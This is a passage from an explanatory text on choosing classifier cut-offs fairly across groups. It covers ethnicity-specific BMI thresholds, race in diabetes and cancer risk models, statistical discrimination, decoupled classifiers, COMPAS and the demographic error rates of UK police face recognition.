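Suppose the classifier uses a blood measurement instead of a risk. In every group, the readings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. They average 0 among people without the condition and 2 among people with it. A reading of x then multiplies a group's odds of the condition by e^(2x − 2), which is less than 1 for readings below 1 and more than 1 for readings above it. The best cut-off is the reading at which the odds reach t ÷ (1 − t):

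best cut-off = 1 + ½ × ln[t ÷ (1 − t) ÷ group's odds]

The table gives the results at t = 20%.

| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 20% | Base rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a person with a reading of 1.0 | 2% | 20% | 60% |
| Best cut-off for the group | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Net benefit with a cut-off of 1.0 | −0.022 | 0.137 | 0.489 |
| Net benefit with a cut-off of 2.25 | 0.005 | 0.078 | 0.239 |
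| Net benefit with the group's best cut-off | 0.005 | 0.137 | 0.537 |
| Net benefit of flagging everybody | −0.225 | 0 | 0.500 |

A cut-off of 1.0 is ideal for the group with a 20% base rate, but it causes a loss in the 2% group equivalent to 22 true positives per 1,000 people. It also gives the 60% group less benefit than flagging everyone would. Raising the cut-off to 2.25 turns the 2% group's loss into a small gain, but removes more than 40% of the 20% group's benefit.

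A compromise cut-off on the reading can still harm one group. If the 2% and 20% groups are the same size, the single cut-off with the highest average net benefit is 1.35. The average is then 0.062, but the net benefit in the 2% group is −0.007. If the laboratory reported each person's risk instead of the reading, a single 20% cut-off would give every group its best result, because it would pick exactly the same people as the three separate cut-offs on the reading.

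A single threshold on a measurement works for every group if the same reading carries the same risk in each. Base rates can still differ, because some groups may have more people with high readings.

BMI doesn't meet this condition. The standard cut-off for obesity, a BMI of 30, comes from studies of White populations. In *Ethnicity-specific BMI cutoffs for obesity based on type 2 diabetes risk*, Caleyachetty, Barber and colleagues (2021) studied the medical records of 1.47 million adults in England, 97,823 of whom developed diabetes over a median follow-up of 6.5 years. After adjusting for age and sex, they found that people in other ethnic groups reached the same diabetes risk as White people with a BMI of 30 at lower BMIs: 23.9 for South Asian people, 26.6 for Arab people, 26.9 for Chinese people and 28.1 for Black people.

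The World Health Organization and NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England, already recommend a lower BMI cut-off of 27.5 for South Asian and Chinese people. WHO's experts based that figure on body fat, not diabetes. NICE also suggests it for preventing diabetes in Black people. By the estimates of Caleyachetty and colleagues, 27.5 is about right for Chinese and Black people but far too high for South Asian people. If BMI in their sample was roughly normally distributed, a cut-off of 27.5 would flag about 30% of the South Asian participants, and 23.9 would flag about 60%.

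These estimates equalise risk but not necessarily benefit. A cut-off of 23.9 is right for South Asian people only if 30 is right for White people and the same advice or treatment helps both groups equally. The exact figure is also uncertain, since an earlier and much smaller study in London found a South Asian equivalent of 25.2.

American guidelines use a lower BMI for Asian Americans too, but the difference has little effect. The American Diabetes Association recommends testing everyone aged 35 or over, and younger adults who are overweight and have another risk factor, which can be belonging to a racial or ethnic minority. Overweight starts at a BMI of 23 for Asian Americans and 25 for everyone else. O'Brien, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical performance and health equity implications*, applied the guideline to a sample of 5,287 US adults and estimated that 83% of adults without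 a diabetes diagnosis qualified for testing. In every racial or ethnic group, the guideline flagged 94% to 98% of people with diabetes or prediabetes, and 50% to 55% of the people it flagged had one of the two conditions. Because it flags almost everyone, it can't treat groups very differently. It may also be little better than testing everybody. Of the people it leaves out, 14% have one of the two conditions, so testing everybody would be better unless the break-even risk is above 14%.

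### Scores that leave out group membership

A risk score that ignores group membership can fail in the same way as a raw measurement. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* shows this with a US diabetes study that uses the same 18,000 people and the same break-even risk of 1.5% as the study by Coots and colleagues. The data come from the 2011 to 2018 National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which combined interviews with blood tests. They cover adults aged 18 to 70 who were not pregnant and had a BMI between 18.5 and 50. The researchers counted people as having diabetes if a blood test showed it or a doctor had diagnosed it. One of their models estimated risk from age and BMI alone, and another also used race and ethnicity.

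The model without race gave a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 a diabetes risk of 1.15%, below the 1.5% cut-off for screening, but the actual rate among Asian patients with that score was close to 2%. It gave a 40-year-old White patient with a BMI of 20.5 a risk of 1.9%, but only 1.3% of similar White patients had diabetes. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and 9% of White patients would have a needless one. In the expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) calculate that a 1.5% cut-off on a score without race amounts to a cut-off of about 1% for White patients and 3% for Asian patients.

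With race in the model, the 1.5% cut-off selects 93% of Asian patients, 90% of Hispanic patients, 88% of Black patients and 76% of White patients. Some people would consider such different rates unfair. To equalise them without changing the total number screened, a health service would have to screen the riskiest 85% of each group, and the cut-off would fall to about 1% for White patients and rise to about 2.5% for Asian patients. About 9% of White patients would then have a test whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits for them, and about 8% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile one.

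Equalising the share of cases missed in each group has a similar effect. With the 1.5% cut-off, the rule misses 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Cut-offs of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients bring both figures to 0.7%. This finds more of the White cases, but only by testing White patients whose risk is too low to justify it, and it misses at least seven times as many of the Asian cases as before.

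| Rule | Lowest risk at which White patients get a test | Lowest risk at which Asian patients get a test |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, race included | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| One cut-off, race left out | about 1% | about 3% |
| Equal screening rates | about 1% | about 2.5% |
| Equal shares of missed cases | 0.9% | 2.5% |

All three attempts at equal treatment set a higher threshold for Asian patients, the group with the higher risk, but the harm to any one patient is again small. If finding one case is still worth 70 tests, an Asian patient with a 2% risk who is not tested loses the equivalent of 0.4 tests, and a White patient with a 1.25% risk who is tested unnecessarily loses about 0.13.

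Corbett-Davies and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on about 15,000 people from the same survey. Their screening rates were lower, at 81% for Asian patients and 69% for White patients, but equalising them again required different cut-offs, 2.2% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. They also proved that, for almost every set of risk distributions, the best rule gives groups different screening rates and false positive rates. Their proofs also showed that if group membership adds information about risk, no rule that ignores it can be the best.

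The same problem arises between women and men in criminal justice. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use, scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who detained everyone with a score of seven or more would hold women to a stricter standard than men. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for women and men, and its Supreme Court accepted the practice in 2016, reasoning that it promotes accuracy.

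### Payoffs that differ between groups

The proof also assumed that the value of a true positive and the value of a false positive don't vary between groups. If they do, each group has its own break-even risk. Suppose the heart attack drug from the previous section, with its 1% risk of a serious side effect, lowers heart attack risk by a tenth in one group and by a fifth in another, so that the break-even risks are 10% and 5%. With a common cut-off of 10%, someone in the second group with an 8% risk of a heart attack would go without a drug that lowers that risk by 1.6 points and adds a 1-point risk of a serious side effect. A common cut-off of 7.5% would be wrong for both groups, since it would give the drug to some people in the first group whom it harms and withhold it from some in the second whom it would help.

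When groups benefit differently from a treatment, a common cut-off on expected gain still applies: treat everyone whose expected benefit is greater than their expected harm. The cut-offs on risk then vary with the size of the benefit, and the formula that Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose for subgroup net benefit allows each group to have its own treatment effect and threshold. In criminal justice, Corbett-Davies and Goel mention the possibility that detaining a Black defendant does more social harm than detaining a White one, which would justify a higher cut-off for Black defendants. Such arguments need evidence on the size of the difference, and trials are rarely large enough to measure a treatment's effect precisely in each ethnic group.

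A decision can also affect people outside the group. A university may think that a diverse class benefits all its students, so the value of admitting one applicant depends on who else gets in. A bank's lending may change the distribution of wealth in the next generation. In such cases, the best cut-off for an applicant depends on more than that applicant's risk.

### Scarce places

If there are too few places for everyone above the break-even risk, the cut-off has to rise. A common cut-off on risk still gives the highest total benefit, provided that payoffs and costs are the same for everyone. If one group's cut-off were 30% and another's 10%, moving a place from a person with a 10% risk to a person with a 30% risk would raise the chance of finding a case by 20 percentage points. But the common cut-off is no longer the best one for each group, because every group would gain from a lower cut-off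 of its own, with the extra places taken from the other groups.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* simulates this conflict with free rides to court. In the United States, a judge typically issues an arrest warrant for anyone who misses a court date, and the person may spend days or weeks in jail. The simulated city has 5,000 White and 5,000 Black residents with court dates, and a budget of $10,000. Rides cost $5 a mile, and Black residents live further from the courthouse on average, as they do in Boston. The allocation that brings the most people to court adds 730 appearances and gives Black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving them half of the rides adds 710 appearances instead.

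Equal shares therefore lead to 20 fewer appearances, a loss of less than 3% of the total. The most efficient rule applies a single cut-off to the increase in a person's chance of appearing per dollar, so living far away counts against a resident just as much as needing the ride less. The researchers described a similar choice to 144 Americans, and only 19% preferred the allocation that kept the most people out of jail. The most common choice matched the make-up of the population. A poll of this size is weak evidence of what the public thinks, and the number of appearances lost under equal shares depends on the distances that the researchers assumed.

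The loss can be much greater if the score is more informative for one group than for another. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) analyse this case mathematically in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*. For illustration, suppose a clinic has 100 appointments for two groups of 1,000 people, and 10% of each group have a disease. The clinic has good medical records for group A and can identify 100 people in it who each have an 80% risk. Its records for group B are so incomplete that everyone in that group gets a score of 10%.

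| Rule | Appointments for group A | Appointments for group B | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off on risk | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Equal shares of each group | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Equal true positive rates | 11 | 89 | 18 |

The common cut-off gives group B no appointments, although group B has as many sick people as group A. Requiring equal true positive rates sends almost nine-tenths of the appointments to the group in which the clinic is mostly guessing. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the loss from this requirement has no upper limit. The same is true of max-min fairness, which maximises the number of cases found per member in whichever group has the fewest.

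Two proposed rules limit how many cases are missed when appointments are shared between groups. Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the cases found per member in each group, weighted by group size. With two groups of equal size, it always finds at least half as many cases as the common cut-off. "Achievable" equal opportunity divides the cases found in each group by the number the clinic would have found by giving that group every appointment, and makes this proportion equal across groups. With two groups, it also finds at least half as many cases as the common cut-off. In the clinic example, both rules split the appointments evenly and find 45 cases, 35 fewer than the common cut-off. Whether group B's claim to some appointments justifies missing those 35 cases is a moral question.

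### Should race be an input?

The diabetes study supports giving the model each patient's race, but many doctors object. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an internal medicine doctor describes having to ask or guess whether a patient was "Black, White, or other" before the software would calculate the patient's risk of heart disease. Critics argue that including race in a calculator encourages doctors and patients to see racial differences in health as biological, when many result from discrimination and living conditions. It may also stigmatise patients and reduce their trust in medicine. Race is a crude category, and a calculator that uses it estimates each person's risk partly from their group's average.

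Medicine has moved partway toward the critics' position. Most American laboratories have stopped adjusting kidney function estimates for race, partly because of concern that the adjustment gave Black patients lower priority for transplants. The American Heart Association has released PREVENT, a heart disease risk calculator that does not use race. As *Exploring the Complexity of Considering Race in the Practice of Medicine* explains, PREVENT instead estimates social deprivation from a patient's postal code. This fits an approach called race-conscious medicine, which treats racism, not race, as a main cause of ill health.

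Defenders of race as an input reply that leaving it out also holds people to different standards, as the 1% and 3% cut-offs show. Better variables might make race unnecessary, but this is hard to achieve. In their 2023 diabetes study, Coots and colleagues added gender, waist circumference, family history of diabetes, income, health insurance, food security and several other factors to the model without race, but it still misstated the groups' risks.

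Evidence from cancer care is more mixed. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients of a Californian health system who had had surgery for colorectal cancer. They predicted whose cancer would return within three years, so that doctors could monitor those patients more closely, and set the cut-off at a 5% risk. The table compares models with and without race and ethnicity, giving net benefit as a percentage of the maximum possible for each group.

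| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Recurrences missed, race left out | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, race included | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| Net benefit, race left out | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Net benefit, race included | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |
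| Net benefit, flagging everybody | 50.5% | 70.5% | 67.5% | 62.3% |

Including race reduced the share of missed recurrences in all three minority groups, and Khor and colleagues conclude that leaving it out may worsen health disparities. But net benefit rose for Hispanic and Asian patients and fell for White and Black patients. Extra information can't lower a group's net benefit if the resulting risks are accurate, so the falls must come from errors in estimating the risks or from chance. The study had only about 76 recurrences among Black patients, so their fall of 1.6 points is equivalent to about one missed recurrence. Hispanic patients would have done best if doctors had monitored all of them closely, because under both models more than 6% of unflagged Hispanic patients had a recurrence, above the 5% cut-off.

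The team also fitted a separate model to each group, so that every risk factor could have a different effect in each. These models were worse at ranking patients by risk, especially in the minority groups, which had fewer patients to train on. Including race can therefore make a model less accurate, even if it is fairer in principle.

Another argument for leaving race out is that including it changes few recommendations. In January 2025, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, extended the earlier diabetes analysis to three other diseases. They took established models that include race and averaged over race to get versions without it. The models with and without race gave the same recommendation to 98% of people for cardiovascular disease, 97% for breast cancer and 95% for lung cancer.

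| | Net benefit per 10,000 people, race left out | Gain from including race |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 158 | 1.76 |

No racial or ethnic group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the diseases. Coots and colleagues had already concluded from the diabetes results that gains this small may not justify using race if doing so damages trust in doctors. The comparison treated the models with race as accurate, so it could not detect harm from including race, which the colorectal study found for some groups. The models without race were simple averages, and a model designed to work without race, such as PREVENT, might do better.

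The case for including race is stronger when treatment is scarce. If only the quarter of people with the highest cardiovascular risk could have statins, the cut-off would be 12%, well above the break-even risk of 7.5%. Including race would then raise the net benefit for Black patients by about 15%, from 533 to about 613 per 10,000. The gain would come from moving statins from lower-risk patients in other groups to higher-risk Black patients.

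The law may rule out this use of race even where it would do the most good. American courts apply heightened scrutiny when a government body bases decisions on race, and in 2023 the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering it in admissions. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) proposes a way to choose a cut-off when capacity is limited, but allows only one cut-off for all groups, to comply with anti-discrimination law. In the blood measurement example, though, one cut-off on a risk that takes account of group membership picks the same people as a separate cut-off on the reading for each group, so a law that allowed only the single cut-off would treat the same rule differently depending on how it was described.

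## What happens to a group for which the classifier is less accurate?

Suppose an employer screens 1,000 local job applicants and 1,000 newcomers, and 30% of each group could do the job well. The employer can check the locals' work history. On that evidence, a quarter have an 80% chance of being able to do the job and the rest have a 13.3% chance. The employer can't check the newcomers' history because they worked abroad, so they all get a score of 30%. The scores are calibrated in both groups, and the base rates are equal. The table shows whom the employer interviews, and the net benefit if the cut-off equals the break-even risk.

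| | Locals | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut-off of 50%** | | |
| Applicants interviewed | 250 | 0 |
| Able applicants interviewed | 200 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Net benefit | 0.15 | 0 |
| **Cut-off of 15%** | | |
| Applicants interviewed | 250 | 1,000 |
| Able applicants interviewed | 200 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| Net benefit | 0.19 | 0.18 |

When a score carries no information about the members of a group, a decision-maker can judge them only by the group's base rate. The employer interviews the whole group if that rate is above the cut-off, and nobody if it is below.

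The classifier does the employer no harm among newcomers, because it gives the better of the two policies available without it, which are to interview all of them or none. Only the applicants gain or lose. Even those who can't do the job benefit from an interview, so a 15% cut-off helps the 700 newcomers who will fail it, while a 50% cut-off denies the 300 able newcomers a chance. If the scores were for benefit fraud, the effects would reverse. A 15% cut-off would send investigators to all 1,000 newcomers, 700 of them innocent, and a 50% cut-off would send them to none.

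Missing information reduces the employer's net benefit most when the cut-off is close to the base rate. At a cut-off of 30%, screening has a net benefit of 0.18 among locals and zero among newcomers. At cut-offs below 13.3% or above 80%, the employer makes the same decision about everyone in both groups, so the locals' work history adds no benefit.

### Statistical discrimination

Economists call this kind of decision statistical discrimination. The employer need not be prejudiced, but uses a group's average to fill gaps in what is known about a person. Edmund Phelps published a theory of it in 1972, and Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain developed it in 1977. In these models, an employer sees a test score that measures ability with some error, and combines it with the average for the applicant's group:

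estimated ability = γ × test score + (1 − γ) × group average

Here γ is the reliability of the test, from 0 if the score is pure noise to 1 if it is exact. Suppose average ability is 50 in two groups, but the test's reliability is 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other. An applicant who scores 80 has an estimated ability of 74 in the group with the more reliable test and 62 in the other. For an applicant who scores 30, the estimates are 34 and 42. An employer who paid everyone their estimated ability would pay both groups the same on average. But an employer who hired only people with an estimate of at least 70 would require a test score of 75 from the group with the more reliable test and 100 from the other.

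A group's average can affect decisions even if the decision-maker doesn't know who belongs to which group. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) considers a lender who estimates each applicant's ability to repay from financial data, such as income. The data fully account for the difference between two groups' averages, so the lender's estimates are calibrated within groups. But among applicants with the same true ability, the average estimate is γ times that ability plus (1 − γ) times their group's average, where γ here is the share of the variation in ability that the data capture. In Reich's illustration, γ is 0.5 and the groups' averages are 0 and −1. Applicants with a true ability of 1 get an average estimate of 0.5 in the group with the higher average and 0 in the other. This gap between equally able applicants is (1 − γ) times the difference in group averages,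 so better data narrow it and removing data can widen it.

### Better information or a lower cut-off

A lender's true positive rate for a group equals its precision times the share of the group it approves, divided by the group's base rate. If the ratio of approval rate to base rate is no higher in the group with the lower base rate than in the other group, the two true positive rates can be equal only if precision is at least as high in the group with the lower base rate. Reich uses this to prove that such a group can reach the same true positive rate only if it makes up a larger share of the people approved than of the people who would repay, or if the lender's decisions are more reliable for it than for the other group. Reich calls improving the lender's data on the group "affirmative information" and compares it with affirmative action, which lowers the group's cut-off.

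The comparison uses a US Census Bureau survey in which 93% of people who had studied beyond high school, and 89% of those who had not, said they had paid their rent, mortgage and utility bills. A model predicted this from each person's assets, debt and income two years earlier. At every cut-off, its true positive rate was lower for the less educated group. For affirmative action, Reich lowered that group's cut-off until the true positive rates matched. For affirmative information, she kept the same cut-off for both groups but gave the model many more facts about the less educated, including their food security, family structure and use of social programmes. This reduced the model's mean squared error for them from 0.098 to 0.092.

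At any cut-off, affirmative action raised the less educated group's true positive rate more than affirmative information did, but borrowers repaid a smaller share of the loans. Reich then let the lender choose new cut-offs to maximise profit. Under affirmative action, the lender became stricter with everyone, so the more educated group's true positive rate fell and the less educated group's rose only modestly. Under affirmative information, the more educated group's rate hardly changed, and the less educated group's rose more than under affirmative action unless defaults were cheap. Once a default cost the lender about 45 times what a good loan earned, which implies a cut-off of about 98%, the lender could not lend profitably under affirmative action.

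The exception for cheap defaults follows from the rule about averages. If the employer in the earlier example could check the newcomers' work history and it resembled the locals', the number of newcomers interviewed would rise from 0 to 250 at a cut-off of 50%. At a cut-off of 15%, it would fall from 1,000 to 250, and 100 able newcomers would lose their interviews. Better information helps members of a group get a benefit only if most of them would otherwise miss out. Reich's comparison also leaves out the burden of collecting the extra data. A real lender would have to ask less educated borrowers questions about food and family that other borrowers never face.

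### One model trained on everyone

A classifier is often less accurate for a small group because its developers trained a single model on everyone's data. Training reduces the total number of errors, and most of the errors are usually in the larger group. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example. In the majority group, everyone with a positive reading on some measurement has the condition and everyone with a negative reading does not, while in the minority group the opposite is true. If the minority is 10% of the population, the best linear model that ignores group membership is 90% accurate overall but wrong about everyone in the minority.

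Adding group membership as an input doesn't solve this. A linear model can use it to raise or lower the scores of the whole minority, but a higher reading still moves everyone's score in the same direction. If the model is to stay right about the majority, it can do no better for the minority than give all its members the same answer. If half of them have the condition, that answer is right half the time. The minority is then in the same position as the newcomers, even though its measurements are perfectly informative.

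Dwork and colleagues define the "cost of coupling" as the largest possible gap between the error of the best single model and that of the best set of separate models. They prove that the cost is at least a quarter for linear models and for decision trees of limited size. The example reaches this figure when the two groups are the same size, because the single model is wrong about 25% of people and the separate models are wrong about none. This is a worst case, so it is a poor guide to how much a typical single model loses. A decision tree of unlimited size has no cost of coupling, because it can contain a different rule for each group, but it needs far more data.

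An alternative is to train several classifiers for each group, each flagging a different number of its members, and then choose one per group. The choice minimises a combined measure of error and unfairness, so the designer has to state how much accuracy to give up for, say, equal numbers of flags. In tests on 47 public datasets, this method improved performance on many and reduced it on far fewer. The datasets had no demographic labels, so the tests used the first yes-or-no variable in each as a stand-in for group membership. The results therefore show that separate models can help when people are grouped by some variable, but not how often they help when that variable is race or sex.

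Each separate model also has less data to learn from, and this weakness showed in the colorectal cancer study. Dwork and colleagues reduce the problem by letting a small group's model also learn from other groups' data. They note that some jurisdictions prohibit separate models for decisions such as hiring, and that it is unclear how finely to divide people by combinations of race, sex and age.

### Tests for harm from separate models

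Ustun, Liu and Parkes proposed two tests in 2019 for whether separate models leave any group worse off. Both compare the error rate that a group gets from its own model with the rate it would get from another one:

- **Rationality:** the group's own model makes no more errors on its members than the single model trained on everyone.
- **Envy-freeness:** the group's own model makes no more errors on its members than any other group's model would.

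A group that passes both tests has no reason, as a group, to ask for a different model from those on offer. This is a weak guarantee, because the group's able members can all still be rejected. At a cut-off of 50%, for example, the employer's rule is to interview no newcomers, although 30% of them could do the job. Nothing in the newcomers' records is informative, so no other model does better and this rule passes both tests. The tests also count errors without weighting them by the break-even risk, so comparing net benefit would be better.

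Many organisations can't run the tests on demographic groups because they don't know, or may not use, people's race or sex. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, propose a method for this situation. One model sorts people into groups by their other characteristics, and each group has its own classifier. The method trains all the models together to maximise each group's gain from using its own classifier instead of a single classifier for everyone or another group's classifier. In experiments on synthetic and real data, it outperformed methods that had access to the demographic labels. This is plausible partly because race and sex may be poor guides to which people need different models.

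But the two tests then apply to the groups that the method finds, not to the demographic groups that prompted the concern. Black patients, for instance, might be spread over several of the new groups and be a minority in each. Every new group could pass both tests even if the method made more errors for Black patients than the single model would have. Checking for this would require demographic data, which the method does not use.

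### Passing over the better candidate

In Dwork's example, the single model rejects every member of the minority who has the quality it is meant to detect and selects every member who lacks it. A milder form of this can occur even if a score is calibrated for the whole population. The table gives a hypothetical example in which a minority makes up 10% of the people at each score.

| Score | Share of everyone who are qualified | Share of the majority | Share of the minority |
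|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 63% | 35% |
| 40% | 40% | 38% | 55% |

An employer using a 50% cut-off would shortlist the minority candidates with a 35% chance of being qualified and reject those with a 55% chance. Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, call this within-group unfairness. It can't occur if, within each group, candidates with higher scores are at least as likely to be qualified as those with lower scores. The paper's term for this property is within-group monotonicity. Calibration within groups guarantees it but is harder to achieve.

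Okati and colleagues measured the problem with US Census Bureau data on about 3.2 million people, using employment as an imperfect stand-in for being qualified. They trained a model on 100,000 people and used another 50,000 to sort its scores into bands. With 15 bands, more than 30% of non-citizens were in a band where non-citizens were more likely to be qualified than those in some higher band. Among people born in the US, the figure was close to zero. Using more bands made the problem worse. Across the whole population, the risk of being in such a band was below 5% with ten or fewer bands and above 12% with 40.

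These figures overstate how many people an employer would pass over. They include every reversal, however small, but a reversal matters only if the cut-off falls between the two bands. Some of the reversals may also be due to chance. If non-citizens were about 7% of the sample, as they are of the US population, each of the 15 bands would have contained only about 230 non-citizens.

Okati and colleagues propose merging neighbouring bands until no group has a reversal, and they give an algorithm that finds the solution with the most bands left. After merging, shortlists drawn from groups of 100 candidates had to be only slightly longer to include the same expected number of qualified people. An employer can use the merged score without knowing a candidate's group. But merging only stops the employer from preferring the weaker minority candidate. In the table, it would give everyone the same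 score, so the employer could no longer tell stronger candidates from weaker ones in either group.

### Police face recognition

Police in the UK search for suspects by comparing a photograph, often from a security camera, with custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software gives each comparison a similarity score, and a cut-off determines which faces it returns as possible matches. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a report from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images, divided equally between Asian, Black and White people. A search counts as a true positive if it finds the right person, and as a false positive if it returns a match when the person isn't in the database.

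| | True positive rate, cut-off 0.8 | False positive rate, cut-off 0.8 | True positive rate, cut-off 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 98.7% | 0.04% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 99.4% | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 99.2% | 5.5% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 99.4% | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 98.9% | 0.4% | 83.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the software found people about equally well in every ethnic group, but its false positive rate was about 140 times as high for Black people as for White people. Comparing true positive rates alone would not have revealed this disparity. The ratio is imprecise because the White figure comes from about one false match, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. At 0.9, there were no false positives in any group, but the software missed 17% of the Black men who were in the database.

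A false match burdens the person whose custody photograph appears in the results, who is usually from the same demographic group as the person in the search photograph. The National Physical Laboratory estimated that if searches had the same ethnic and gender mix as arrests, Black women would be 9% of the people wrongly returned as the best match at a cut-off of 0.7, although they are about 1% of people arrested. Real searches are likely to produce more false matches than the test did at the same cut-off, because the police database has about 19 million images.

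According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, and a trained operator and an investigator must check each match before anyone acts on it. That check is not always reliable. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that in November 2026, police inspectors found that some investigators didn't know a match was only intelligence, not evidence. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

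The choice of cut-off also depends on who bears the errors. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The Home Office has since bought replacement software, and its *Summary* (2025) of tests on that software reports settings with high accuracy and no significant difference between groups. Such differences remain common elsewhere. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, describes them in the September 2026 results of the US standards agency's tests of face recognition software from many companies.

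### When almost nobody is on the list

Live face recognition compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist. Very few of them are on it, so the base rate is very low. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of the same volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each. The table applies its results to a million passers-by from each group, 100 of whom are on a watchlist of 18,000 people. The cut-off for a match is 45 on the software's scale.

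| | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 92 | 120 | 43% |
| Asian | 95 | 710 | 12% |
| Black | 96 | 3,520 | 3% |
| Black women | 94 | 5,020 | 2% |

An alert is nearly as likely to be right as wrong for a White person, but almost certainly wrong for a Black woman. Because the cut-off is a similarity score rather than a probability that the match is correct, police who wanted equally reliable alerts would have to require a higher score for Black women than for White men.

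Some police deployments have used a cut-off of 55. At that setting, precision for all the groups together would be about 34%, with 89 correct alerts and 175 false ones per million people. The National Physical Laboratory considers the software equitable at 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But the test produced only seven false alerts at this cut-off, from three people, two of them Black and one Asian. That is too few to show that the groups' false positive rates are equal, although it shows that the rates are low.

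A shorter watchlist reduces the number of false alerts, but not necessarily the share of alerts that are false. The laboratory estimates that a list a tenth as long produces a tenth as many false alerts. If the people removed were as likely to walk past as the people who remain, it would also produce about a tenth as many correct alerts, and the share that are false would stay the same. The laboratory's criterion for equity does not measure that share. At a cut-off of 50, the software fails the criterion with a list of 18,000, because more than 1 in 1,000 Black women would set off a false alert, and passes with a list of 1,800.

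Precision can be very high in actual use. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and they led to 962 arrests. The false positive rate was 0.0003%, or about 1 in 330,000. These figures imply that police scanned roughly 3 million faces and correctly matched about 1 in 1,600 of them, which is about 200 times the false positive rate. Ten false alerts are too few for a useful comparison of ethnic groups.

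A very low false positive rate doesn't make screening worthwhile if there is almost nobody to find. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces. The system produced one false match and did not lead directly to any arrests.

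## Why can the classifier not be equal across groups on every measure?

When two groups have different base rates, a classifier that makes mistakes has to differ between them on at least one measure that people reasonably use to judge fairness. This follows from arithmetic, so it applies to human judges as much as to software. More data or a better model can narrow the gaps that arise when a classifier is less accurate for one group, but no model short of a perfect one can remove every gap.

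### Three criteria

Predictive parity, error-rate parity and calibration within groups are different ideas of equal treatment. Under predictive parity, flagged people are equally likely to have the condition in every group. Under error-rate parity, people who have the condition are flagged at the same rate in every group, and people who don't have it are also flagged at the same rate in every group. Calibration within groups means that a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. The running example satisfies error-rate parity but is far from predictive parity.

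### The COMPAS dispute

Broward County, Florida, uses COMPAS scores mainly to decide which defendants to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them to criminal records. The scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe, which makes the tool, labels 5 to 7 as medium risk and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts defendants as flagged if they scored 5 or more, and as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new offence within two years. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, but both sides of the dispute relied on them.

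| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (reoffenders missed) | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| False omission rate | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to be flagged. COMPAS also missed a much larger share of White reoffenders than of Black reoffenders. Northpointe replied that precision was about the same in both groups. Other critics showed that the scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

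The gap grew when ProPublica raised its cut-off, which some critics also thought was too low, and counted only scores of 8 or more as flags. Black defendants were then three times as likely as White defendants to be falsely rated high-risk.

### Why equal precision means unequal errors

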